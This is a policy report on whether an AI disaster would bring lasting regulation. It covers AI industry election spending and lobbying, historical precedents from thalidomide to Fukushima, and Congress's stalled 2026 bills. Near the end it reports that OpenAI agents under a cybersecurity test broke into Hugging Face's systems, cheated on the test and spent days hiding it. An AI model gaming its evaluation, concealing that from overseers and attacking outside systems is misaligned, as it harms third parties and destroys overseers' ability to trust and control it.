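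Most of the other money has not been spent. Meta's state committees spent about $1.9 million, while two more held $65 million between them, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit aligned with the White House's deregulatory AI agenda, pledged another $100 million, The Nation (2026) reported. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants limits on political money, counted more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors before the election in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

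AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races. The largest fight by far was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City involving Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Just before the vote, Piper (2026) wrote in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the attacks had helped Bores gain support. He still lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

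After that race, the networks avoided close contests. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest amount, $4.8 million, supported the Republican Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

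Win rates are a poor measure of this spending's effect. By midsummer, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, but many such candidates would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes the same tactic of backing likely winners in the cryptocurrency industry, whose main super PAC supported the winner in all 74 of its safe or likely seats but in only 10 of its 18 competitive races.

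The losses don't prove that voters punished AI companies either. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans in close races would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertising. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night, but someone who objects to a data centre's noise or effect on electricity bills may have no opinion on whether the government should license AI models.

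Lobbying attracts less attention than election spending and continues after campaigns end. In 2024, Meta reported spending $24.4 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta's total covers every subject it lobbies on, including privacy and child safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both set records in the first quarter of 2026, according to Political Bytes (2026).

### Whether the companies would stay united

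Reform is much easier when its opponents split. Australia banned rapid-fire rifles in 1996 because conservative leaders were willing to overrule many of their own supporters. AI companies are divided already:

- **Anthropic** endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed and opposed a ten-year federal block on state AI laws.
- **OpenAI** has moved away from its early support for licensing. Altman asked Congress in 2023 to create an agency to license the most powerful models. In 2025 he told senators that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead.
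- **Google** asked the White House in 2025 for national rules that would override state laws on advanced models, but signed the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI.
- **Meta** refused to sign that code, which OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.
- **Andreessen Horowitz**, the investment firm, wants government to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone.

Most of the rules that AI companies have supported require them to publish safety plans or report incidents. Those duties cost a large company little and aren't restrictive in the sense used here, so the companies' support is weak evidence that they would accept a limit on what they may build.

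A licensing law would be more likely to divide AI companies. The largest developers could afford the lawyers and safety tests, and might welcome a rule that kept smaller rivals out. Start-ups, their investors and companies that let anyone download their models would have much more to lose. In Wilson's terms, both the benefits and the costs of the law would then be concentrated, and the companies that gained would have a reason to defend it for years. Their support would help the law last, but it would also give them strong influence over how strict it was.

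Employees can make it harder for a company to fight regulation. In June 2026 Brockman told OpenAI staff that he was sorry Leading the Future had become such a distraction for them and that he had no plans to give more, though he had been expected to give another $25 million. A month later, according to Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, a group of employees said they would put more than $200,000 into a rival super PAC. That is far less than Brockman gave, but skilled researchers can also threaten to leave, and more of them might do so after a disaster.

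A lawsuit has complicated any joint promise to slow down. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public calls for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

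Competitors can legally lobby together for a law even when they can't legally agree among themselves to slow down. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against trucking companies. The lawsuit therefore gives companies that want to slow down a reason to ask Congress to make every company do so. It could also lead executives to say less in public.

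After a disaster, the other developers would have good reason to blame the company responsible and present themselves as careful. They would probably agree to rules aimed at whatever that company had done wrong. A general pause would cost all of them money, so they would be more likely to oppose it together, perhaps by arguing that China would overtake the United States.

### Money without a movement

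AI companies are far richer than gun makers. Sturm, Ruger, one of the largest gun makers in the United States, had sales of about $536 million in 2024, while Campaign Legal Center values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. AI companies could pay for a much larger campaign than the NRA ever could.

They have no equivalent of the NRA's members, however. Millions of people use chatbots, but few would choose a senator on that basis. Companies without a movement have sometimes mobilised their customers instead. In 2015 Uber used its app to turn riders against a proposed limit on its cars in New York, and the city backed down, only to impose a limit three years later. TikTok urged its users to call Congress in March 2024, and within a week the House voted 352 to 65 to force its sale or ban it. (President Trump then put off enforcing the law for about a year.)

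Some users might fight harder for AI than they did for Uber. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users protested so strongly that it restored the model for paying customers within days. Some people had come to treat the model as a companion. If such attachments spread, a law that removed a popular AI system could give the industry the committed supporters it now lacks. A law that stopped companies training the next model would probably provoke less anger, because it would take nothing away from users.

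For now, the politics of AI looks more like environmental politics than gun politics. The voters who care most about AI want less of it near their homes, and no comparable group of voters opposes them. A restriction should therefore be easier to pass after a disaster than gun control has been. The environmental comparison suggests the advantage is modest, since committed green voters moved Republican senators by only a point or two.

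The industry's money would probably matter most two or three years later, when officials were writing detailed rules and few voters were watching. Preemption would be especially useful to the companies then, because a single federal law would close the state legislatures to campaigners, much as gun laws closed the courts and city councils. Congress twice failed to limit state AI laws in 2025 because members of both parties objected, according to NOTUS.

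Campaigners for AI regulation would need members of their own to resist that, but so far they depend heavily on money from one company, Anthropic. This dependence would be hardest for Public First if an Anthropic model caused the disaster, because the public would want to punish Public First's largest known donor. Public First would then have to decide whether to keep taking the money.

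## Disasters in other fields, and what writers on AI infer from them

Drug makers, electricity companies and banks were also rich and well connected when disasters struck their industries, and several still came under restrictions that lasted decades. Other equally famous disasters led only to reporting duties or to little change. Lasting restrictions usually grew out of proposals or laws that existed before the disaster, and the size of the disaster explains surprisingly little. Writers on AI draw opposite conclusions from the same few cases.

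| Shock | Main restriction that followed | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1961 | US ban on selling new drugs without proof that they work (1962) | In force |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Stricter US rules on reactor staff and emergency plans | In force |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Swedish deadline of 2010 for closing all reactors (1980) | In force, but dropped in 2010 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Closure of all Italian reactors (by 1990) | In force |
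| Attacks of September 2001 | Federal screening of US air passengers (2001) | In force |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | US limits on banks' risk-taking (2010) | In force, but looser |
| Fukushima, 2011 | German deadline of 2022 for closing all reactors (2011) | In force |
| COVID-19, 2020 | No ban on the riskiest virus research | Nothing to keep |

### Drugs and nuclear power

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe limb defects in an estimated 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe, before its makers began withdrawing it in late 1961. The United States largely avoided the disaster, with very few affected babies, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices, and his colleagues had just weakened his bill when the *Washington Post* reported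 Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed a strong law within three months, with no votes against it.

The law's best-known rule required companies to prove that a new drug worked; they already had to show that it was safe. This requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which did work, and Kefauver had wanted the rule before the scandal. His measures against high prices dropped out of the bill.

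The 1962 US requirement that companies prove a drug works before selling it is still in force, although the FDA now accepts less evidence for some drugs. It has survived serious criticism, including a 1973 estimate by the economist Sam Peltzman that it had more than halved the number of new drugs. Large drug makers probably had little reason to seek repeal once they had learned to run the trials, since the requirement keeps out smaller rivals. It is the closest precedent for licensing AI models, because in both cases a company needs approval before it can release the product.

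Three Mile Island is a weaker precedent than people often assume. On 28 March 1979 a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident caused no measurable harm to health, but about 140,000 people fled. Regulators then tightened the rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body. The regulator approved no new reactors until 2012.

But Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40 per cent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident, when the industry already had serious economic problems. That fits Baumgartner and Jones's view that the nuclear option was practically dead by 1974. No federal law banned reactors after the accident either. Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor restarted in 1985 and supplied power until 2019, as Physics Today notes, and in 2024 its owner agreed to restart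 it to supply Microsoft's data centres. The stricter safety rules also attracted opponents, including a Republican Congress that targeted them in the 1990s, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*.

Sweden reacted more strongly than the United States to the same accident. After a referendum in 1980, its parliament decided to close every Swedish reactor by 2010. Governments closed two, and in June 2010 parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace the remaining ten. The deadline would count as durable under the ten-year test used here, but it had very little effect. Delaying a restriction for decades gives its opponents time to remove it before it takes effect.

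*AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports a warning from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that a Chernobyl-style AI catastrophe is only a matter of time. The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 killed about 30 people within three months and spread fallout across Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and Italy closed all its reactors. When a later government tried to revive nuclear power, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in a second referendum, held three months after the Fukushima accident. France, which had far more reactors, went on building them.

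The Fukushima accident of March 2011 comes closest to a controlled comparison, because governments everywhere saw the same event at the same time. All of Japan's reactors shut down, but AI Impacts notes that some later reopened. Germany, about 9,000 kilometres away, decided within four months to close all of its reactors by the end of 2022. The loss of Russian gas delayed the last three closures until April 2023. Britain kept its plans for new reactors.

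Germany differed from Britain mainly in the laws and politics already in place before the Fukushima accident. An earlier government had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's government had weakened it only a few months before the accident. Merkel therefore needed only to return to a plan that industry and officials already knew. The Greens, a party with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, were also about to win a state election in one of her strongholds.

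Worldwide, the number of operating reactors still rose, from 420 in 1989 to 443 in 2019, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. A disaster can end an industry in one country while it continues elsewhere. This matters more for AI than for nuclear power, because people in a country that bans a model may still be able to use it over the internet.

### Attacks, a banking crisis and a pandemic

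The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to lasting restrictions, mostly on passengers and airlines and hardly any on aircraft manufacturers. Ten weeks later Congress created the Transportation Security Administration to screen passengers, and airlines had to fit stronger cockpit doors. Both measures remain, but some of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act expired in 2020.

Even a failed attack can lead to a lasting rule. In December 2001 a man tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe, and from 2006 until 2025 the TSA made passengers at American airports take off their shoes. If terrorists used an AI system to cause a disaster, governments might similarly impose identity checks and monitoring on users before they limited what companies could build.

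After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress took 22 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, which barred banks from some kinds of speculation and put the larger ones under closer supervision. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that the response to the crisis succeeded because all the major economies suffered at once, experts understood the cause, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act.

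That account leaves out how slowly the American rules were written and how they were later loosened. Three years after the Dodd-Frank Act passed, regulators had finished only about two-fifths of the detailed rules it called for, and banks had lobbied over many of them. In 2018 Congress, with votes from both parties, raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve partly blamed the looser approach in its own review. Most of Dodd-Frank survived because a House bill to dismantle it did not pass the Senate. An AI law may face a similar danger, because full repeal is hard but an amendment that changes one number can remove a large part of an industry from the strictest rules.

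People who expect an AI disaster to produce little lasting regulation cite COVID-19 most often. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of the true toll range from about 19 million to 36 million. Many biosecurity experts were already worried about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Nobody could rule out a laboratory leak as the cause of the pandemic, yet there was still no global ban on this research in 2025. In May of that year, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for the most dangerous research of this kind, but a later president can withdraw that order.

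Some places responded to the Covid-19 pandemic by making their laws less restrictive, as several US states did with guns. By late 2021 more than half of US states had passed laws limiting the powers of public health officials. People had experienced lockdowns and mask rules as well as the virus, and many blamed the government's response more than the lack of earlier safeguards.

Computer attacks are less famous but probably more like a likely AI disaster. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, locking files and demanding payment. According to Chatham House, it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and the world around $8 billion. A similar attack by an AI system would therefore easily pass the billion-dollar threshold used here. Britain centralised its response to such emergencies, but neither it nor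 any international body restricted what software companies could sell.

In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company stopped the pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol. The Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, ordered pipeline operators to report attacks and strengthen their defences. The new duties fell on companies like the one attacked. An AI attack on a power grid could similarly lead to strict new rules for electricity companies and none for AI developers.

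### When a shock leads to an agreement between countries

Chernobyl produced two treaties within five months. One requires governments to warn other countries of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries can ask for help. Both are still in force, but neither limits reactor construction, so they are closer to California's reporting duty than to restrictive regulation. Fukushima had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led at first only to a non-binding action plan.

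Comparing Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19 helps to show when countries agree on something after a shock. The four are well documented, people in AI debates often cite them, and they differ in how much cooperation followed. Agreement came most easily when five conditions were already in place:

- An established body had the expertise and standing to bring governments together.
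- The cause was clear.
- The harm crossed borders.
- The main governments had compatible interests.
- A workable solution was available.

Chernobyl met all five conditions. The Soviet Union and its rivals already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff could draft treaties, and Swedish workers detected the fallout two days after the explosion. The Three Mile Island accident did no harm outside the United States, so other governments treated it as an American problem to learn from. With Covid, governments disagreed about the origin of the virus, competed for vaccines and took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States is not part of it.

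The ozone case is the most encouraging of the four for someone who wants restriction. Scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most of their use in spray cans in 1978, before anyone had found a hole in the ozone layer. After researchers reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and countries have since phased out about 98 per cent of the substances it covers. Governments acted without television coverage of crowds of victims. But the chemical industry had substitutes to sell, whereas there is no obvious substitute for advanced AI.

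Five conditions are a lot to draw from four cases. Chernobyl and the ozone hole had nearly all of them, so nobody can tell which ones mattered. Once a treaty has been signed, it is also easy to conclude that governments' interests must have been compatible. The comparison also concerns international agreements, which are harder to reach than national laws. A single government could license AI models even if none of the conditions about borders were met.

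### Whether a disaster would stop AI research

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk, makes the most confident prediction of restriction. It rejects the comparison with Covid, arguing that people see pandemics as natural but would blame the industry for a disaster caused by a well-known technology company, as they do after a nuclear meltdown. The post uses Three Mile Island as a precedent and predicts a response like the one to the September 11 attacks, with new agencies, larger intelligence budgets and probably a war in the wrong country. It expects that AI companies would at least have to go through approvals like those for new drugs.

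The replies found several weaknesses:

- **Blame.** If a nuclear warhead exploded in a city, experts might argue for a year over whether an AI system, human hackers or poor security had caused it. By the time most of them agreed, the public would have moved on.
- **Exemptions.** Rules after nuclear accidents restricted power stations but left weapons alone. By analogy, ordinary people might lose access to powerful chips while AI laboratories carried on.
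- **Enforcement.** Inspectors can detect uranium, but anyone can order chips and copy code.
- **Size.** A large disaster might bring strong regulation, while a small one, which is more likely to come first, might not.

The post acknowledged that the difference between natural and man-made disasters was not the only factor, but still argued that rules in the United States and Britain could slow research everywhere, because so many leading researchers lived there. That argument was reasonable for the most advanced work, but it is weaker now that the best downloadable Chinese models are only months behind the leading American ones.

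An obvious culprit doesn't always lead to lasting restrictions, either. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. Nearly everyone blamed BP, the company in charge of the well. The government stopped deep-water drilling for about five months, and regulators wrote stricter rules in 2016 but loosened parts of them in 2019. Congress never passed a major law on drilling safety, though it had passed one on tankers and oil spills after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which also had an obvious culprit in the oil industry.

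The Tuskegee syphilis study is a better precedent for restricting research than Three Mile Island. In 1972 the press revealed that government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had for decades left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated to study the disease. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, and research institutions that receive federal money still need a review board's approval for studies on people. The boards slow research and sometimes block it, but the field did not shut down. History supports the prediction fairly well if "curtailed" means that researchers need permission, but much less if it means a general halt.

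### What has to be ready beforehand

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think that a disaster will achieve little unless the public already understands the danger. Suppose an AI system that controls hospital equipment kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. A family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation, and some have begun debating whether hospitals should have kept the patients alive at all. These campaigners consider the release of ChatGPT a more effective warning, at least for people who had been sure that computers could not do certain things and suddenly saw one do them.

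This argument is persuasive for confusing events, and it matches Birkland's finding that disasters produce many rival explanations. Thalidomide is the best case against it. Few Americans in 1962 had strong views on how the FDA tested drugs, yet Congress acted within months. Kefauver already had a bill, and photographs of children made the harm clear. A few well-placed politicians may be able to make up for an unprepared public if the cause is clear.

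A Chatham House paper argues that rapid progress on global AI rules may become possible only in a crisis. It says four things decide whether any reform lasts: how leaders describe the event, whether someone has the accepted authority to act, whether official channels for action already exist, and whether enough of the important players gain from keeping the reform. The paper considers lasting reform most likely after an event that hurts all the major powers equally, in a field such as finance where people already trust the experts. It therefore recommends investing now in AI safety institutes and in agreements that governments could activate quickly.

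The creation of the TSA contradicts the claim that crises rarely create institutions from scratch. Congress built a new national agency after the September 11 attacks, and it has outlasted many carefully planned reforms. Covid showed that having an institution in place does not ensure a coordinated response. The World Health Organization had emergency procedures and had revised its rules after the SARS outbreak of 2003, yet governments mostly acted alone. Chatham House replies that the organisation lacked enforcement powers and had already grown weak. That is true, but it means a forecaster has to judge an institution's strength before a crisis, which is much harder than judging it afterwards.

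Prepared plans also need not be restrictive. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were rehearsing how the public and politicians might react to a major AI disaster. They were also briefing members of Congress, hoping to influence any law that followed. If Chatham House is right that the side with a plan has the advantage, these preparations could give the companies that advantage.

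Researchers who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, have set a much stricter test. The event has to be sudden and surprising, people have to feel its effects, and it has to happen early enough for governments to respond. People also have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, and advocates need a workable policy ready. An AI-assisted pandemic would be shocking enough, but investigators might never prove that AI had helped, and the public might want more AI to develop vaccines. A cyberattack that cut off water or power would be easier to connect with AI, but people might simply demand better AI defences.

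Requiring so many conditions at once makes durable regulation look unlikely almost by definition. But an event that shocks people also tends to surprise them, so the conditions are more likely to occur together than multiplying their separate chances would suggest. Some past restrictions were also adopted without all the conditions being met. Ozone loss led to restrictions even though it was gradual and invisible, and scientists had predicted it.

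Mad cow disease is an even odder exception, because it had nothing to do with genetically modified crops. Yet AI Impacts links it to a sharp rise in European opposition to them between 1996 and 1999. The cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, may also have contributed. The national bans that followed amounted to a European moratorium, which AI Impacts considered still in place in 2023. A public that has just learned to distrust one kind of expert may restrict a different technology. The strict test is more useful for judging whether an event would lead to a worldwide halt than whether it would lead to a national licensing law, which is much easier to achieve.

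### Whether a disaster could speed AI up

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), warns that a disaster might help the companies that build AI. It reasons that a superintelligence would not fail clumsily and leave people time to respond, so any disaster that humanity could learn from would come from a weaker system. Companies could then say the real problem lay elsewhere. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might ask for permission to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, companies might say a more intelligent model would have noticed.

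The supplement's main precedent is the failure to ban gain-of-function research after Covid. The 2001 attacks also fit the argument, since Americans responded by spending heavily on security technology. Chernobyl fits it badly, because Italy closed its reactors even though Western nuclear companies could truthfully say that their reactors were safer than the Soviet design.

Yudkowsky and Soares also allow for the opposite outcome, in which politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence might use a minor AI disaster as a reason to do it. Similarly, some American officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government in 2001, and they used the September 11 attacks to justify it, although Iraq had not carried them out. The Iraq war is a poor model for good policy, but Kefauver also used a shock to pass a drug law he had already prepared.

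A more hopeful argument is that leaders may not need a disaster to act. Most past dangers did not clearly threaten the politicians who had to deal with them, but uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, including them. If leaders came to believe this, they would treat AI as seriously as a possible war. Supporters of this view point out that governments took nuclear weapons very seriously before anyone had exploded one.

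Governments raced to build the bomb before the first nuclear explosion. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed international control only in 1946, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and could not agree on the terms. By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Leaders who fear for their own lives may choose restraint, but those who don't trust their rivals may well choose an arms race instead.

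People who doubt that leaders will respond to abstract arguments have suggested vivid fiction as a substitute for a real disaster. The idea has some precedent. President Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, had left him "greatly depressed", and four years later he signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles. He had other reasons to sign it, including a new Soviet leader who was willing to negotiate.

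### How famous cases mislead

Nearly all these arguments use disasters that people remember, and people may remember some of them because a law followed. Suppose that 20 out of 100 serious disasters lead to lasting restrictions, and that writers remember 80 per cent of those 20 but only 10 per cent of the rest. They would then know of 16 disasters that led to lasting restrictions and 8 that did not, and might conclude that two disasters in three have this result, when the real figure is one in five.

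Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) deliberately studied oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes after which regulation usually did change, because they wanted to know how it changed. *Recalibrating risk*, their closing chapter of the book *Policy Shock*, names American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible cases of little reform, and a US acid rain programme adopted in 1990 as a reform that no crisis preceded. Even among the book's cases, responses ranged from tighter standards to cosmetic measures that hid inaction.

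Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, avoided this problem by studying 85 countries, whether or not they had suffered a famous disaster. Governments had rated their own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk. The researchers checked whether ratings improved more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 in countries that had more frequent or more severe floods, storms and other hazards in the earlier period. Because some countries always suffer more disasters, they compared each country's hazards with its own long-term average.

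Countries that had suffered more severe disasters had not improved more. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, whether the researchers measured severity by deaths, economic losses or the number of people affected. Yet 63 of the 85 countries reported some improvement. A historian who chose one of those countries and found a recent flood could easily have written a convincing account of how the flood led to reform, even though countries without a bad flood were improving too.

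The study is a limited guide to AI because governments assessed their own work, and preparing for floods differs from restricting an industry. It also can't be used to test the LessWrong post's claim that the response depends on having a culprit, since nobody can blame a company for an earthquake. Still, it suggests that forecasters should be slow to assume that a worse disaster leads to a stricter law.

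The sample can reasonably be limited to famous disasters, because the forecast is about an AI disaster that everyone notices. But it is a mistake to include events that became famous only because of the law that followed while leaving out others that were equally shocking at the time. A fair list of oil spills would include Deepwater Horizon as well as *Exxon Valdez*, and a fair list of responses to Fukushima would cover every country with reactors, most of which kept them running.

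## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

Recent AI incidents have led to many proposals but few binding limits. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and within days two members of Congress proposed letting the federal government shut down AI models. By early December Congress had passed none of the bills described below. States passed laws on chatbots linked to the deaths of teenagers, but the laws were milder than many campaigners wanted.

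### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, though nobody died. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR told senators that the agents had been cheating on the test and had spent days trying to hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

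The breach therefore counts as an incident, not a disaster. It is still the closest case so far, because AI systems harmed an outsider without being told to, and OpenAI soon admitted that its models were responsible. Washington did not spend a year arguing over whether AI had been involved, which some replies to the LessWrong post had expected to happen after a disaster.

### Bills in the House

When OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026).

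Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that companies that defied such an order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill is restrictive in the sense used here because it would let officials take a model out of use.

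Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and that the bill applies to systems offered to third parties. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so a new model could escape the rules during its first months, when officials would know least about it. The federal cybersecurity agency would settle the details of coverage, but it could hardly override an exclusion in the statute.

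The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 3 September, also had a sponsor from each party. It would give the federal standards institute a year to write security standards for organisations that use AI agents. Sabin (2026) notes in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. Several technology companies supported the bill, including the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Because the bill forbids nothing, their support is weak evidence of how the industry would react to a restriction.

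Both bills needed the help of the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, who largely decides what reaches the House floor. Johnson said in mid-September that AI companies could "self-police", and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He also signalled that the House would do nothing about AI before it left for a six-week recess.

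### The Senate talks

The most promising bill came from Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress.

The talks gained some momentum when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 10 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the warning had prompted some lawmakers to act. People familiar with the talks thought this was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. By this account, Coxon's warning moved senators more than the breach had, though the breach probably made the warning easier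 to believe.

The draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. It would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Cruz said the draft addressed catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which again was not what had happened at Hugging Face.

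OpenAI wanted a law too. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote on 9 September, "The AI policy window is open, for now." But Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was already publicly voicing doubts. She opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak, and she wanted independent testing. On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the elections as "essentially shut". Republican senators had barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch the day before.

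By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was still no agreement between the parties, so any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck session between the elections and January (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The bill stopped in the Commerce Committee, and even after a committee vote its sponsors would still have needed 60 votes on the Senate floor. Disagreements with Anthropic also put an agreement on hold when the three senators were close to proposing a bill, according to a Punchbowl News report relayed by Newsquawk (2026).

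Two other Senate bills got no further. One, introduced by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal in 2025, months before the breach, would set up a testing programme for advanced AI in the Energy Department and bar developers from releasing such systems without taking part. In September the two senators asked Senate leaders for a vote, citing "rogue AI agent swarms" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The leaders did not hold one before the elections.

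On 29 September, Democrat Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass an AI risk and security bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senate Democrats had lost a vote on bump stocks the same way in 2024. Such a defeat is weak evidence of how many senators supported the bill.

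| Measure | Key date in 2026 | Where it had stopped |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | House Homeland Security Committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 3 September | House, where the Speaker opposed action before the elections |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | 10 September | Senate Commerce Committee |
| Hawley and Blumenthal testing bill | 15 September | Senate leaders, who held no vote before the elections |
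| Warner risk and security bill | 29 September | One objection on the Senate floor |
| FRONTIER Act | 19 November (revised outline) | House, with the sponsors still to publish new text |

Solender suggests that the parties in Congress still cooperate during crises, citing the 2022 gun law and large bills on infrastructure and semiconductors. These examples are only partly encouraging, because the infrastructure and semiconductor laws mainly spent money, and the gun law followed the killing of 31 people in ten days.

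### The hearing and the courts

Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. He said that Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told senators that the recent incidents were "our warning shots" and that people might not be so lucky next time.

The senators at the hearing did not split neatly by party. Democrat Gary Peters and Republican Joni Ernst both worried that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. Democrat Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems caused. Paul Ohm, a law professor, urged senators to consider strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful, for cases where AI agents cause injury, death or damage to vital infrastructure.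 A liability rule would not count as restrictive in this report, though it could make some models too risky to sell.

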